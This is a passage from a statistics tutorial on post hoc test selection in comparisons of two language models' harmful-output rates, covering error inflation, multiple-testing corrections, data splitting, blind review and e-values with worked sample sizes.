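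Suppose an evaluator has two equally large sets of prompts, one on medical topics and one on weapons. The evaluator compares the models' raw rates in each set and runs a test only on the set with the larger gap. If the models are equally safe, that gap will be significant whenever either gap would have been, so the false-alarm rate is 9.8%, the same as for running both tests and hiding the worse result. Other ways of choosing a single test raise the false-alarm rate less, because the evaluator will not always pick the most favourable candidate. The rate for reporting the best of all the candidates is therefore an upper limit.

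Gelman and Loken think this happens much more often than deliberate searching and rarely feels like cheating. One of their cases is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The key result was not significant among American students when the researchers used the same questionnaire as in Denmark, but it became significant after they dropped two questions that fitted poorly with the others. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping the questions may have been sensible, but the researchers decided to do it because of the data. An evaluator who drops two unreliable criteria from a grading rule after seeing the scores is in the same position.

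With a broad hypothesis, an evaluator can easily let the results determine the test without noticing. "The new model is less safe" could show up as more harmful responses, more severe ones, or failures in only one language, and an evaluator could defend a test of any of these as the natural one. Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on what the analyst would have done with different data, because it is a statement about data that did not occur. They therefore criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, though they admit this may seem unfair. Readers can seldom tell from a finished report what the analyst would have done. Gelman and Loken add that the problem would be small in studies with large real differences, large samples and little noise. Few studies of rare harmful outputs meet these conditions.

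### Requiring every test to agree

In safety work, choosing the test after seeing the results can also lower power. A cautious analyst might report a rise in harm only if every candidate test finds one, and a developer who would prefer not to report a rise might run several tests and publish the one with the largest p-value. Both will report a significant rise only when all the tests reject the null hypothesis. If five independent tests each have 80% power, all five reject 0.8^5 of the time, or about 33%, so the analyst and the developer would each fail to report a real rise about 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test.

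The next table compares the two rules for five tests, each with a 5% level and 80% power, assuming normally distributed test statistics. The false-alarm rates apply when the models do not differ on any outcome.

| When the analyst reports a rise | Correlation between tests | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one planned test rejects | – | 5% | 80% |
| Any of the five rejects | 0 | 22.6% | over 99.9% |
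| Any of the five rejects | 0.5 | about 18% | about 98% |
| All five reject | 0 | under 0.001% | 33% |
| All five reject | 0.5 | about 0.1% | about 51% |

Neither rule has the planned 80% power, even though every row uses the same number of prompts. The differences are smaller with only the two closely related tests from the running example, where power is about 82% if one rejection is enough and about 71% if both tests must reject.

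Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, notes that requiring every test to reject keeps the false-alarm rate at that of a single test (here 5%), so the rule needs no correction, but its power is low. The 5% limit matters when only some outcomes have changed. If four have changed a great deal and the fifth has not changed at all, the analyst will, up to 5% of the time, wrongly claim that all five changed. For five independent tests to reach 80% power under this rule, each would need a power of about 96%.

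A false alarm may delay a release or require the developer to do more testing, while a missed rise exposes users to a more harmful model. An evaluator who requires tests to agree for the sake of rigour makes false alarms less likely but missed rises more likely, and readers will not notice this if the report gives only the planned power.

### When a late choice is harmless

A late choice does not always raise the false-alarm rate. It is harmless if the evaluator chooses using only information that is independent of the test statistics when the null hypothesis is true. Whichever test the evaluator picks, its chance of rejecting is then still 5%:

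false-alarm rate = Σ P(choose test j) × P(test j rejects, given that choice) = Σ P(choose test j) × 5% = 5%

In any comparison of two groups, the pooled results with the labels removed are information of this kind. Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, worked out how researchers may use them in clinical trials when something goes so wrong that the original plan no longer makes sense. Their main tool is the permutation test. The analyst keeps every outcome as it is, reassigns the labels at random many times, and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the treatment does nothing, every assignment of labels was equally likely, whatever the pooled outcomes look like, so the analyst can use those outcomes to choose the test.

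Posch and Proschan illustrate this with a trial of diets for lowering blood pressure. Suppose the outcome had been a rise of at least 10 points, and too few participants in the whole trial had one for any test to reach significance. The investigators could have lowered the threshold to 5 points without raising the false-alarm rate, as long as they did not know who had followed which diet. Similarly, if the pooled results contain almost no responses of severity grade 3, an evaluator can switch to counting grades 2 and 3 together before learning which model gave which response. When prompts come in families, the evaluator should reassign labels to whole families, so that related responses stay together.

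Switching to an exact test because there are too few harmful responses can be harmless for the same reason. The decision depends on the total number of harmful responses from both models, which Fisher's exact test for two separate samples already treats as fixed. In a paired design, the evaluator can even look at the share of discordant prompts, as long as the evaluator cannot see which model failed on them.

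For continuous outcomes the idea is older. In *A Conversation with Robert V. Hogg* (2007), Hogg recalls noticing in about 1963 that when two samples come from the same distribution, their sorted pooled values are independent of any distribution-free test statistic, such as one based on ranks. An analyst can therefore use the shape of the pooled data to choose a suitable rank test. Hogg, Fisher and Randles developed a practical two-sample test from this in 1975. *Hogg's Adaptive Test*, by Kloke and Kimes, documents a software version in which two statistics calculated from the data select one of four ways of scoring the ranks, and the program then runs the corresponding test. Hogg found that choosing the test this way gave much better power across a variety of distributions than always using one test, such as the Wilcoxon test. The method would suit a classifier that gives each response a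 harm score between 0 and 1. It offers little when responses are only classified as harmful or not, because the pooled data then show only the total number of harmful responses.

Removing the labels may not hide the models' identities, however. Posch and Proschan imagine an unscrupulous investigator who looks at "blinded" data on deaths, serious illness and the level of the study drug in each patient's blood. The drug level reveals who received the treatment, so the investigator can pick whichever of the other two outcomes looks better. Language models can probably be identified in a similar way, by their recurring phrases, formatting or style of refusal, so an evaluator who reads the pooled transcripts may soon know which model is which. Pooled counts from a script are safer, although Posch and Proschan show that even summary figures can reveal the answer if chosen badly.

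In such cases the permutation test is still valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A significant result shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the things the investigator looked at. For two language models, this might only mean they write differently. Posch and Proschan found one exception, in which the investigator chooses between just two outcomes and no data are missing. The choice then cannot raise the false-alarm rate. If the treatment affects one outcome and not the other, a false alarm requires a significant result on the unaffected outcome, which happens at most 5% of the time. Missing data break this guarantee because the number of missing values acts as a further outcome. Empty replies that a grader skips would have the same effect.

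The guarantee has another gap if the evaluator did not plan to use a permutation test from the start, because they could in theory keep the original test whenever the pooled data favour it and switch otherwise. Posch and Proschan consider the resulting inflation of the type I error rate minuscule in large trials, where the common tests and their permutation versions give nearly identical answers. With only a handful of harmful responses, the two can differ noticeably, so a plan for rare outputs should name a permutation or exact test beforehand. The guarantee also does not cover preliminary checks that use the model labels, such as a check for equal variances between the models; simulations have measured how much those checks matter.

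### Whether the error rate is inflated at all

Rubin, a psychologist, argues that the usual account of inflated error rates is mistaken. In his view, a Type I error rate applies to a particular claim, and only tests that could have led to that claim count toward it. A researcher who will announce that "at least one of these five outcomes changed" after any significant result has five chances to be wrong and needs a correction. If the researcher claims only that the third outcome changed, only the third test counts, and the error rate is 5%, however many other tests they ran and whether or not they reported them.

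In Rubin's main example, a researcher gets a p-value of 0.061, removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that the real procedure included both tests. If they are treated as independent, the error rate is up to 9.8%. Rubin replies that this figure applies to a joint claim the researcher never made. He argues that the reported claim concerns only data without outliers, and that if the researcher removed outliers in every imagined repetition, false alarms would occur 5% of the time. Rubin gives Gelman and Loken the same answer: an analysis the researcher didn't run matters only if the claim covers it too.

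Goeman, a biostatistician, thinks Rubin has misunderstood the purpose of corrections for multiple tests. Goeman's (2022) review of Rubin's earlier paper, *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, discusses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and announce the one significant result. If no colour causes acne, the chance of at least one false claim is 64%. If two colours do, it is still 60%. Corrections can therefore protect against false claims about individual colours whether or not some colours do cause acne. Goeman also finds Rubin's rules illogical because they allow researchers to claim, without a correction, that teal jelly beans cause acne, but not that some colour does, although the second claim follows from the first.

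Rubin responds that Goeman confuses an error rate for a family of hypotheses with the error rates of the individual hypotheses in it. Greenland (2022), in another review of the same paper, agrees with Rubin and says that many epidemiologists have long held this view. As a compromise between full correction and none, Greenland suggests multilevel models, which estimate all the effects together.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic. If many evaluators compare equally safe models and each reports the best of five independent tests, 22.6% of them will report a difference. The two sides disagree about whether that figure applies to any one evaluator's claim. Rubin compares the search to testing 20 athletes for banned drugs, where picking out the athlete who tested positive does not make that athlete's test less accurate. That is true of the athletes because each test answers a separate question.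 Five tests of whether a model has become less safe are more like five tests of the same athlete, so the other four results are relevant to judging the positive one.

Rubin accepts that hidden null results can bias the broader conclusion if they count as evidence of no effect and bear on the same theory. Rubin calls this a theoretical error and keeps the term "Type I error" for the narrow statistical claim. Which error rate matters to an evaluator depends on what readers will do with the result. A developer holds back a release because it concludes that the model is less safe, not because severity rose on one subset of prompts under one version of a grading rule. Any of the five tests could have led to that conclusion, so the 22.6% describes the risk in the decision better than the 5% does, even if Rubin is right about the narrow claim. Listing all the tests would let readers judge for themselves.

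### Choosing the significance level late

An evaluator who uses only one test can still choose its significance level after seeing the p-value. Hemerik and Koning (2025), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, examined this because some scientists want to lower the usual level from 0.05 to 0.005. If both levels became acceptable, a researcher with a p-value of 0.003 would be tempted to claim significance at 0.005, and one with a p-value of 0.03 would use 0.05 instead.

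Such a researcher still raises a false alarm in only 5% of studies with no real effect, since they reject whenever the p-value is at most 0.05. The stricter level, however, has lost its meaning. The researcher uses it only when the p-value is already below it, so if there is no real effect, every claim at the 0.005 level is false. Hemerik and Koning measure the damage by dividing the actual error rate by the level the researcher chose, and averaging over repeated studies. A valid test with a fixed level gives an average of at most 1. With the two levels, the average is 1.9:

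0.005 × (1 / 0.005) + 0.045 × (1 / 0.05) = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

If the researcher can choose any level up to some maximum and always sets it equal to the p-value, the average is infinite. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*. An analyst who would reject at level p for any p-value up to 0.10 has an error rate of 10%, whatever level they report. So when a safety report calls a rise "significant at the 0.1% level", the error rate is only guaranteed to be no higher than the largest level at which its writers would have reported a rise. Both papers point to e-values as a measure of evidence that allows the level to be chosen after seeing the results, but tests based on them have less power.

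A stricter significance level also lowers power. In the running example, 1,139 prompts give 80% power at the 5% level but about 50% at the 0.5% level. An evaluator who plans for the 5% level and then switches to 0.5% will miss the rise about half the time.

### Why observed power adds nothing

After a non-significant result, evaluators often want to know whether the test had enough power. Some calculate observed power, which takes the observed difference as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed why this is useless. If the observed difference is z standard errors from zero, the observed power of a two-sided test at the 5% level is

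Φ(|z| - 1.96) + Φ(-|z| - 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to 73%, 0.05 to 50%, 0.20 to 25% and 0.50 to 10%. The 50% is easy to understand: if the true difference lay exactly at the threshold for significance, half of all repetitions would fall above it and half below.

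Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, so reporting that the power "turned out to be low" only repeats that the result was not significant. Observed power can also mislead, because some analysts treat a non-significant result as better evidence of no difference when the power was high. If two evaluations of the same size give p-values of 0.10 and 0.50, their observed powers are 38% and 10%. By this reasoning, the first is better evidence that the new model is safe, even though it found a larger difference.

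A power calculation after the run can be informative if the effect size it assumes was not taken from the data. Suppose the developer's policy treats a rise from 2% to 4% as unacceptable, and the evaluator ran 500 prompts per model. The power to detect that rise is 46% if the prompts are unrelated. If the results then show that the prompts came in families of 20 with an ICC of 0.10, the power is only about 19%. Neither figure uses the observed difference between the models. The evaluator can also use data from the run to improve the estimates of the base rate and the ICC, then recalculate the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for the test they actually used. But if they chose that test because of its result, the calculation does not give the power of the whole procedure, which includes choosing the test.

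### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results overestimate the true effect. With few prompts, a difference has to be large to reach significance, so the estimates that pass are those that chance has pushed upward. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it by dividing the average size of the significant estimates by the true effect.

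The table shows approximate values for the running example, where the true rise is 2 percentage points. The grouped prompts are in families of 20 with an ICC of 0.10, and each model has separate families.

| Prompts per model | Power | Smallest significant difference | Average significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, grouped | 19% | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 500, unrelated | 46% | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
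| 1,139, unrelated | 80% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

In the first row, any significant estimate overstates the rise by at least 80%, and the average significant estimate is 2.3 times the true rise. Gelman and Carlin call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error. Here fewer than 1% of the significant results would wrongly show the old model to be more harmful, but that share grows quickly as power falls towards 5%.

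Choosing the most favourable of several tests makes the exaggeration worse, because the evaluator selects for luck both when choosing the test and when applying the significance threshold. The exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. Suppose the evaluator trusts the estimate of 4.6 points and plans a follow-up to detect a rise from 2% to 6.6%. The standard formula gives a sample size of about 300 unrelated prompts per model. Because the true rise is only 2 points, the follow-up has about 30% power. It will probably find nothing significant, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the first result was a false positive.

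## Theory: designs that allow a late choice, and what they cost in prompts

An evaluator who expects to choose the test after seeing the results can plan ahead by using one of several designs that hold the false-alarm rate at 5% while leaving some decisions open. These designs differ in which decisions stay open and how many prompts they need. The baseline in the running example is one planned test, which needs 1,139 unrelated prompts per model, or 3,301 if the prompts come in families of 20. Grouping prompts this way also multiplies the number needed by roughly 2.9 in every other design.

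### Correcting for a list of tests

Before the run, the evaluator writes down K candidate tests. Afterwards, they may report any test whose p-value is below 5%/K. This rule, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% because the tests' separate false-alarm rates add up to at most 5%.

With five tests, each has a level of 1%, and the threshold in the sample-size formula rises from 1.96 to 2.576 standard errors:

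n = (2.576 + 0.842)² × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,694

This is 1.49 times the original 1,139 prompts. An evaluator who applies the correction but keeps the original number has about 59% power. The required number of prompts grows slowly as the list gets longer, because the normal distribution has thin tails, so a much stricter significance level raises the threshold only a little.

| Tests on the list | Level for each test | Prompts per model | With families of 20 |
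|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,139 | 3,301 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1,379 | 3,997 |
| 5 | 1% | 1,694 | 4,911 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,931 | 5,598 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2,166 | 6,282 |
| 28 | 0.18% | 2,280 | 6,612 |

Holm's procedure improves on this without requiring more prompts. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The first finding is as hard to reach as before, but later ones are easier.

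### Measuring how much the tests overlap

Bonferroni takes no account of correlation between the tests. A permutation method from Westfall and Young (1993) does, so it costs less when they overlap. It works as follows:

1. Run all K tests on the real results and note the smallest p-value.
2. Reassign the model labels at random, run all K tests again and note the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times.
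4. Take as the corrected p-value the share of these smallest p-values, counting the real one, that are no larger than the real one.

Correlated tests tend to produce their small p-values in the same reassignments, so the smallest of five p-values is less extreme than it would be for unrelated tests. With five unrelated tests, this "min-p" method needs about 1,687 prompts per model, which is hardly better than Bonferroni. It needs about 1,630 if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and about 1,410 if the correlation is 0.9. In the running example, the harmful-output rate and mean severity had a correlation of 0.92, which reduces the number of prompts needed to keep both tests open from 1,379 to about 1,250. The gains can be much larger with long lists of tests. In simulations, *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*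 (2011) found that the method had between 20% and 250% more power than Holm's procedure, with the largest gains where there were many strongly correlated tests.

As with a single permutation test, the evaluator reassigns labels to whole families. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator flips a coin for each family and, on heads, swaps the two models' labels on all of its prompts.

A paired design also needs at least six families in which the models' scores differ. With five, there are only 32 ways to swap the models' scores within families, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, and no result could be significant at the 5% level. There may be fewer than six such families when harmful outputs are rare and concentrated in a few scenarios.

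The permutation guarantee is also slightly narrower than Bonferroni's. It is exact when the two models behave identically on every outcome on the list. If they differ on some outcomes, the corrected p-values for the others are reliable only if the tests of those other outcomes vary together much as they would if the models were identical on the whole list.

### Choosing a group of findings

An evaluator who runs many tests may care more about a pattern than about any single test. Suppose they test 20 topics separately, then notice that six topics related to weapons look worse. Blanchard, Neuvial and Roquain (2017), in *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control*, give a limit on the number of false alarms that holds for every possible group at once, so the evaluator can pick the group after seeing the p-values.

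The simplest form of the method uses the thresholds 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on, which are multiples of 5%/20. For the k-th threshold, the evaluator counts the p-values in the group at or above it and adds k - 1. The smallest total is the upper limit on the number of topics in the group that have not changed. If the six p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.0045, 0.03 and 0.20, the first threshold gives 5 and the second gives 2 + 1 = 3. No later threshold gives a smaller total, so with 95% confidence at least three of the six topics have really changed. Bonferroni would have confirmed only one. The evaluator cannot say which three changed, and these thresholds require the p-values to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Topics with separate prompt families should come close to meeting this requirement.

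### Exploring one half and confirming on the other

All of these methods need a list of tests, so they cannot cover behavior nobody has thought of yet. Splitting the data removes that restriction. The evaluator divides the prompts at random into two halves, explores the first half freely, writes down one test, and runs it once on the second half. The choice depends only on the first half, so the test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) points out that evaluators can use human judgment between the two steps. An evaluator can read transcripts from the first half with the model names showing, discover a new kind of refusal, rewrite the grading rule, and apply the new rule to the untouched half.

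The split must keep each family of prompts, meaning all rewordings of one scenario, in the same half. Otherwise, a chance run of failures on one scenario will appear in both halves, and the second half's results will partly repeat the first's.

The confirming half has to be as large as a whole study with one planned test, so an even split needs 2,278 prompts per model, or about 6,602 if the prompts come in families. By this calculation, Bonferroni needs more prompts than the split once there are 28 or more tests. Researchers can also use the exploring half to choose the direction of the test. A one-sided test then needs 897 prompts in each half, or 1,794 in total, and Bonferroni with two-sided tests needs more than that once there are seven or more tests.

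These break-even points make splitting look better than it is, because they assume the exploration leads to the right test. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) describes how the statistician David Cox studied a case in which one of several populations has a raised mean. Cox defined the effective power of a split as the probability of both picking the right population in the first part and confirming it in the second. Suppose an evaluator measures five unrelated outcomes, of which only one has risen from 2% to 4%, and picks the outcome with the largest standardized gap in the first half. With 1,139 prompts per half, they pick the right one about 88% of the time and confirm it in 80% of those cases, so the effective power is about 70%. Testing all five outcomes with a Bonferroni correction on the same 2,278 prompts detects the rise about 92% of the time. With 28 unrelated outcomes,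 the number at which the two designs supposedly break even, the effective power of the split is only about 55%, against 80% for Bonferroni.

More general analyses reach similar conclusions. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) considers a procedure that screens tests on one part of the data and applies Bonferroni to the survivors on the other part. It finds that the smallest effect this procedure can reliably detect is no smaller than with plain Bonferroni. *Protocols for Observational Studies* reports that Bonferroni did better in simulated randomized trials, while splitting did better in observational studies. In an observational study, researchers allow for hidden differences between the groups, which leaves many hypotheses with no chance of reaching significance, and a first look at part of the data can remove these. An evaluator who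 gives both models the same prompts controls that source of bias, so the evaluation is closer to a randomized trial. Splitting is therefore worth the extra prompts mainly when people explore in ways that no list could have anticipated.

The part used for exploration can sometimes be much smaller than half the data. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) describes one study in which 10% of the data was about 13,800 pairs, plenty for planning, and another in which 10% would have been 23 pairs, probably too few to choose well among 46 hypotheses. Rare harmful outputs are closer to the second case, since on a tenth of 1,139 prompts the old model would typically give two harmful responses and the new one four or five. In the example with five outcomes, using 30% of the 2,278 prompts for exploration gives an effective power of about 67%, and using 40% gives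 about 71%. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) also finds that power varies considerably with the split, though a range of fractions comes close to the best. Without hidden bias, its optimized split performs about as well as Bonferroni, and both perform better than a simple traditional split.

In cross-screening, the evaluator uses the first half of the prompts to plan a test and the second half to run it, then does the reverse, with both tests at the 2.5% level. With five outcomes and 2,278 prompts, this raises the effective power from 70% to about 76%. The method requires either two analysts who do not talk to each other or an automatic selection rule, because anyone who has explored one half can no longer plan a fair test for it.

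Another way to waste fewer prompts is to keep the half used for exploring in the final test and calculate the p-value only among datasets that would have led to the same choice of test. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) cites simulations in which such conditional tests had significantly more power than splitting. The evaluator must state exactly which results would have led to which test, and that is hard for someone who has been reading transcripts.

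### Choosing while the model names are hidden

Choosing from pooled results without model labels costs no extra prompts, and with a permutation test the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

This is a routine step in clinical trials. E9, a statistical guideline issued in 1998 by ICH, a body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, describes a "blind review" between the last observation and the unmasking of the treatments. During this review, statisticians check the data and finalize the planned analysis. An AI evaluator can do the same by using a script to merge the two models' scores without the models' names. The evaluator then decides how to handle outliers and empty replies, sets severity thresholds, chooses the test, and records these decisions before attaching the names.

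The evaluator can also revise the sample size in this way. Suppose the pooled harmful-output rate after the first few hundred prompts is 6%, when the plan implied 3%. If the evaluator still wants to detect a two-point rise, the test must now distinguish 5% from 7%, and the formula gives 2,210 prompts per model. Stopping at 1,139 would give a power of about 52%. The pooled results also improve the estimate of the ICC. If it turns out to be 0.20 instead of 0.10, the design effect is 4.8, and the original comparison needs about 5,463 prompts per model in 274 families. In a paired design, the requirement depends on the share of prompts on which the models disagree. If that share is 6% instead of the expected 4%, the requirement rises from 778 unrelated prompts to 1,170.

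A real difference between the models hardly distorts these estimates. With separate families, a rise from 2% to 4% adds only about 0.003 to the pooled ICC. The pooled rate is 3% whether the models' rates are 2% and 4% or both 3%, and the required sample is almost the same. To keep the false-alarm rate exact, the evaluator can reassign labels separately among the prompts run before the revision and among those run after it.

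Hiding the labels is harder in language model evaluations than in clinical trials, because the old model has often taken the same test before. If its recorded responses to these prompts include 23 harmful ones, an evaluator who sees a pooled count of 68 knows that the new model gave 45. Running the old model again helps little, since it will probably fail on many of the same prompts. Knowing the old model's rate on other prompts is less of a problem. The evaluator can then guess from a high pooled count that the new model is worse, but if the two models are equal, that count does not reveal which one happened to fail more often on these prompts. The guess therefore cannot raise the false-alarm rate. The safest arrangement is to use new prompts, to have someone who has not seen the old results make the choice, or to register the analysis before the next model exists.

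ICH is also preparing E20, a guideline on trials that make prespecified changes after an interim analysis, according to EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. ICH endorsed a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in June 2025. FDA published the draft that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". E20 was still a draft after the June 2026 ICH assembly, which finalized only an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

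### Changing the test halfway

A combination test lets the evaluator look at labelled results partway through and then change the rest of the study. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains the method with Fisher's product test. The first batch of prompts gives a p-value P₁, and a second, independent batch gives P₂. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at once if P₁ is very small, and otherwise rejects it if P₁ × P₂ is at most a constant c fixed in advance.

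In a two-sided 5% test, the level for detecting a rise is 2.5%, which makes c 0.0038. The evaluator can also use this value as the threshold for stopping after the first batch. The rule is equivalent to running the second test at a level of 0.0038/P₁. Because this level depends only on the first batch, the evaluator can choose the second test and its sample size after seeing P₁. The false-alarm rate, averaged over all possible first batches, is still 2.5%.

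If the evaluator changes nothing, two equal batches need about 1,200 unrelated prompts per model in total, some 6% more than a single planned test. When the rise is real, about a quarter of studies can stop after the first batch. If the evaluator does make a change, the number of extra prompts needed depends on the first batch's result. With a P₁ of 0.05, the second test has a level of 7.6% and needs about 750 more prompts per model for 80% power, while with a P₁ of 0.50, its level is only 0.76% and it needs about 1,550. Splitting would have given the second test its full level in both cases, so a combination test is better only if the first batch is likely to contribute evidence.

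Suppose an evaluator tests the harmful-output rate in the first batch and severity in the second. If the product of the two p-values is significant, the evaluator can conclude only that at least one of the two measures has risen. Claiming specifically that severity rose requires a further correction. The second batch must also consist of new prompt families.

### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the e-value is at least 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, those cases alone would bring the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which the definition rules out. The same argument, a case of Markov's inequality, works for any level α with the threshold 1/α.

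For example, suppose that in a paired comparison 3% of prompts draw a harmful response only from the new model and 1% only from the old one, as in one version of the running example. The evaluator starts with an e-value of 1 and goes through unrelated prompts one at a time. They multiply the e-value by 1.5 whenever only the new model fails and by 0.5 whenever only the old model fails. If the models are equally safe, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and the average factor is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. After 18 failures of the new model alone and 6 of the old model alone, the e-value is about 23, enough to reject. At the assumed rates, 24 disagreements would take about 600 prompts.

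These factors are likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each observation is under the two hypotheses. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) approximates the average number of observations such e-values need to reach a threshold as the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average increase in the e-value's logarithm per observation. Here that is 3.00/0.131, or about 23 disagreements.

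When prompts are grouped into families, the evaluator can't multiply by a factor for every prompt, because the second failure in a family is partly predictable from the first. One simple solution is to apply the factor once per family, based on which model gave more harmful responses in that family.

#### Stopping and changing tests

The evaluator may check the e-value after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the run continues. This result, Ville's inequality, extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence. An ordinary p-value no longer limits the false positive rate to 5% when the evaluator checks it repeatedly and stops when the result is favourable.

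Brannath and Fischer note that each new factor only has to average at most 1 given everything observed so far. The evaluator can therefore design the next factor after studying the earlier results, for example by switching from the harmful-output rate to severity for the next batch. As with a combination test, the final result then counts against the claim that neither the rate nor severity has changed. Brannath and Fischer show that the two methods are formally equivalent. A combination test is an e-value whose final value is either 0 or exactly 1/α. It uses the whole permitted false-alarm rate, which gives it more power, but a failed test leaves no evidence for a later study to build on.

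#### Choosing the level afterwards

E-values also let the analyst choose the significance level after seeing the results. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) restates a short proof by Peter Grünwald. Suppose the analyst picks a level α in any way and rejects if the e-value is at least 1/α, and the outcome is scored as 1/α if they reject and 0 otherwise. The score cannot exceed the e-value, so its average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An analyst with an e-value of 100 may therefore report a rejection at the 1% level, even if they would have reported one at 5% had the e-value been 20.

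Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, defines a post-hoc p-value as one that allows the significance level to be chosen after seeing the data, and proves that p has this property exactly when 1/p is an e-value. An evaluator who wants this freedom therefore can't save prompts by using a method that avoids e-values. Chugg and colleagues describe the guarantee as a limit on expected loss, whereas the usual guarantee limits the probability of an error. If a false claim at the 1% level does five times as much damage as one at the 5% level, the average damage stays within the limit, but more than 1% of claims at the 1% level could be false alarms.

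#### Choosing among several e-values

Reporting the largest of several e-values is invalid. Suppose five independent e-values each equal 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1, but the largest has an expected value of about 4.5 and reaches 20 in 22.6% of studies. The average of the five still has an expected value of 1, so it is an e-value, whether or not the five are independent. The evaluator may use unequal weights if they are fixed before seeing the results. The drawback of averaging is that when four e-values are near zero, the fifth must reach about 100 to bring the equally weighted average to 20.

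Similarly, an evaluator who follows a single e-value over time may reject at a level fixed in advance if the e-value reached the threshold at any point, even if it fell back later. But Hartog and Lei point out that the highest value reached is not itself an e-value, so the evaluator cannot use it to choose the level afterwards.

#### The cost in prompts

Markov's inequality holds for every possible e-value, so it is conservative for any particular one. In Koning's example with a single normal observation, an ordinary 5% test rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds 3.14, while the same ratio used as an e-value has to reach 20. With a fixed number of prompts, the e-value test needs a signal of 3.43 standard errors for 80% power, compared with 2.49 for an ordinary one-sided test. Sample size grows with the square of the signal needed, so the e-value test takes about 1.9 times as many prompts.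 In the running example, the requirement rises from 897 unrelated prompts per model to 1,706. The larger study's false-alarm rate is only about 0.5%, much stricter than the 5% target.

To look for a change in either direction, the evaluator can average an e-value for a rise and one for a fall, which takes about 1,970 prompts, compared with 1,139 for the ordinary two-sided test. If the evaluator also wants to choose among five outcomes after seeing the results, averaging ten e-values takes about 2,560 prompts, compared with 1,694 for a Bonferroni correction. Hartog and Lei also warn that with a fixed sample and standard hypotheses, the best e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values.

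Stopping early can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the evaluator checks the two-sided e-value after every prompt, a maximum of about 1,520 prompts per model gives 80% power. When the rate has risen to 4%, the study stops after about 900 prompts on average, fewer than the 1,139 a fixed test needs. When the models are equally safe, the study nearly always runs to the maximum. An evaluator with a hard limit on prompts has to plan for 1,520, so the method suits evaluations in which prompts arrive over time or are expensive to grade.

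Some evaluators also want to decide afterwards how to weight each topic in the overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) studies this for intervals that stay valid under continuous checking, with AI evaluation by prompt family as one application. If the weights are fixed beforehand, a single interval can use all the prompts. Keeping a separate interval for each topic allows any weighting later, but makes the overall interval wider by a factor of at least √J for J equally weighted topics. With five topics, getting back to the original width takes at least five times as many prompts. An evaluator who can list a few plausible weightings in advance can avoid most of this increase. To show that the new model is worse under every weighting on the list, each comparison can use the full 5% level, because all of them have to succeed.

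### Simulating the whole decision rule

Sometimes the evaluator knows exactly how the results will determine the test, but no formula covers the procedure. They can then write the rule as a program and find its false-alarm rate and power by simulation. The program has to include the step that selects the test. For grouped yes-or-no outcomes with separate families for each model, the steps are:

1. Write the full rule in code, including exclusions, the choice of test and the final decision.
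2. Set the harmful-output rate p, the ICC, the family size m and the number of families F.
3. For each family, draw a rate from a beta distribution with parameters p × (1 - ICC)/ICC and (1 - p) × (1 - ICC)/ICC. At an ICC of 0.10, these are 0.18 and 8.82 for a rate of 2%, and 0.36 and 8.64 for a rate of 4%.
4. Draw m responses from each family, each harmful with that family's rate. If the rule uses severity, give every harmful response a grade.
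5. Apply the whole rule and record whether it reports a difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 10,000 times with both models at 2%. If the rule reports a difference more than 5% of the time, make the level of the final test stricter and try again.
7. Keep that level, set the new model's rate to 4%, and increase F until the rule reports a difference in 80% of runs.

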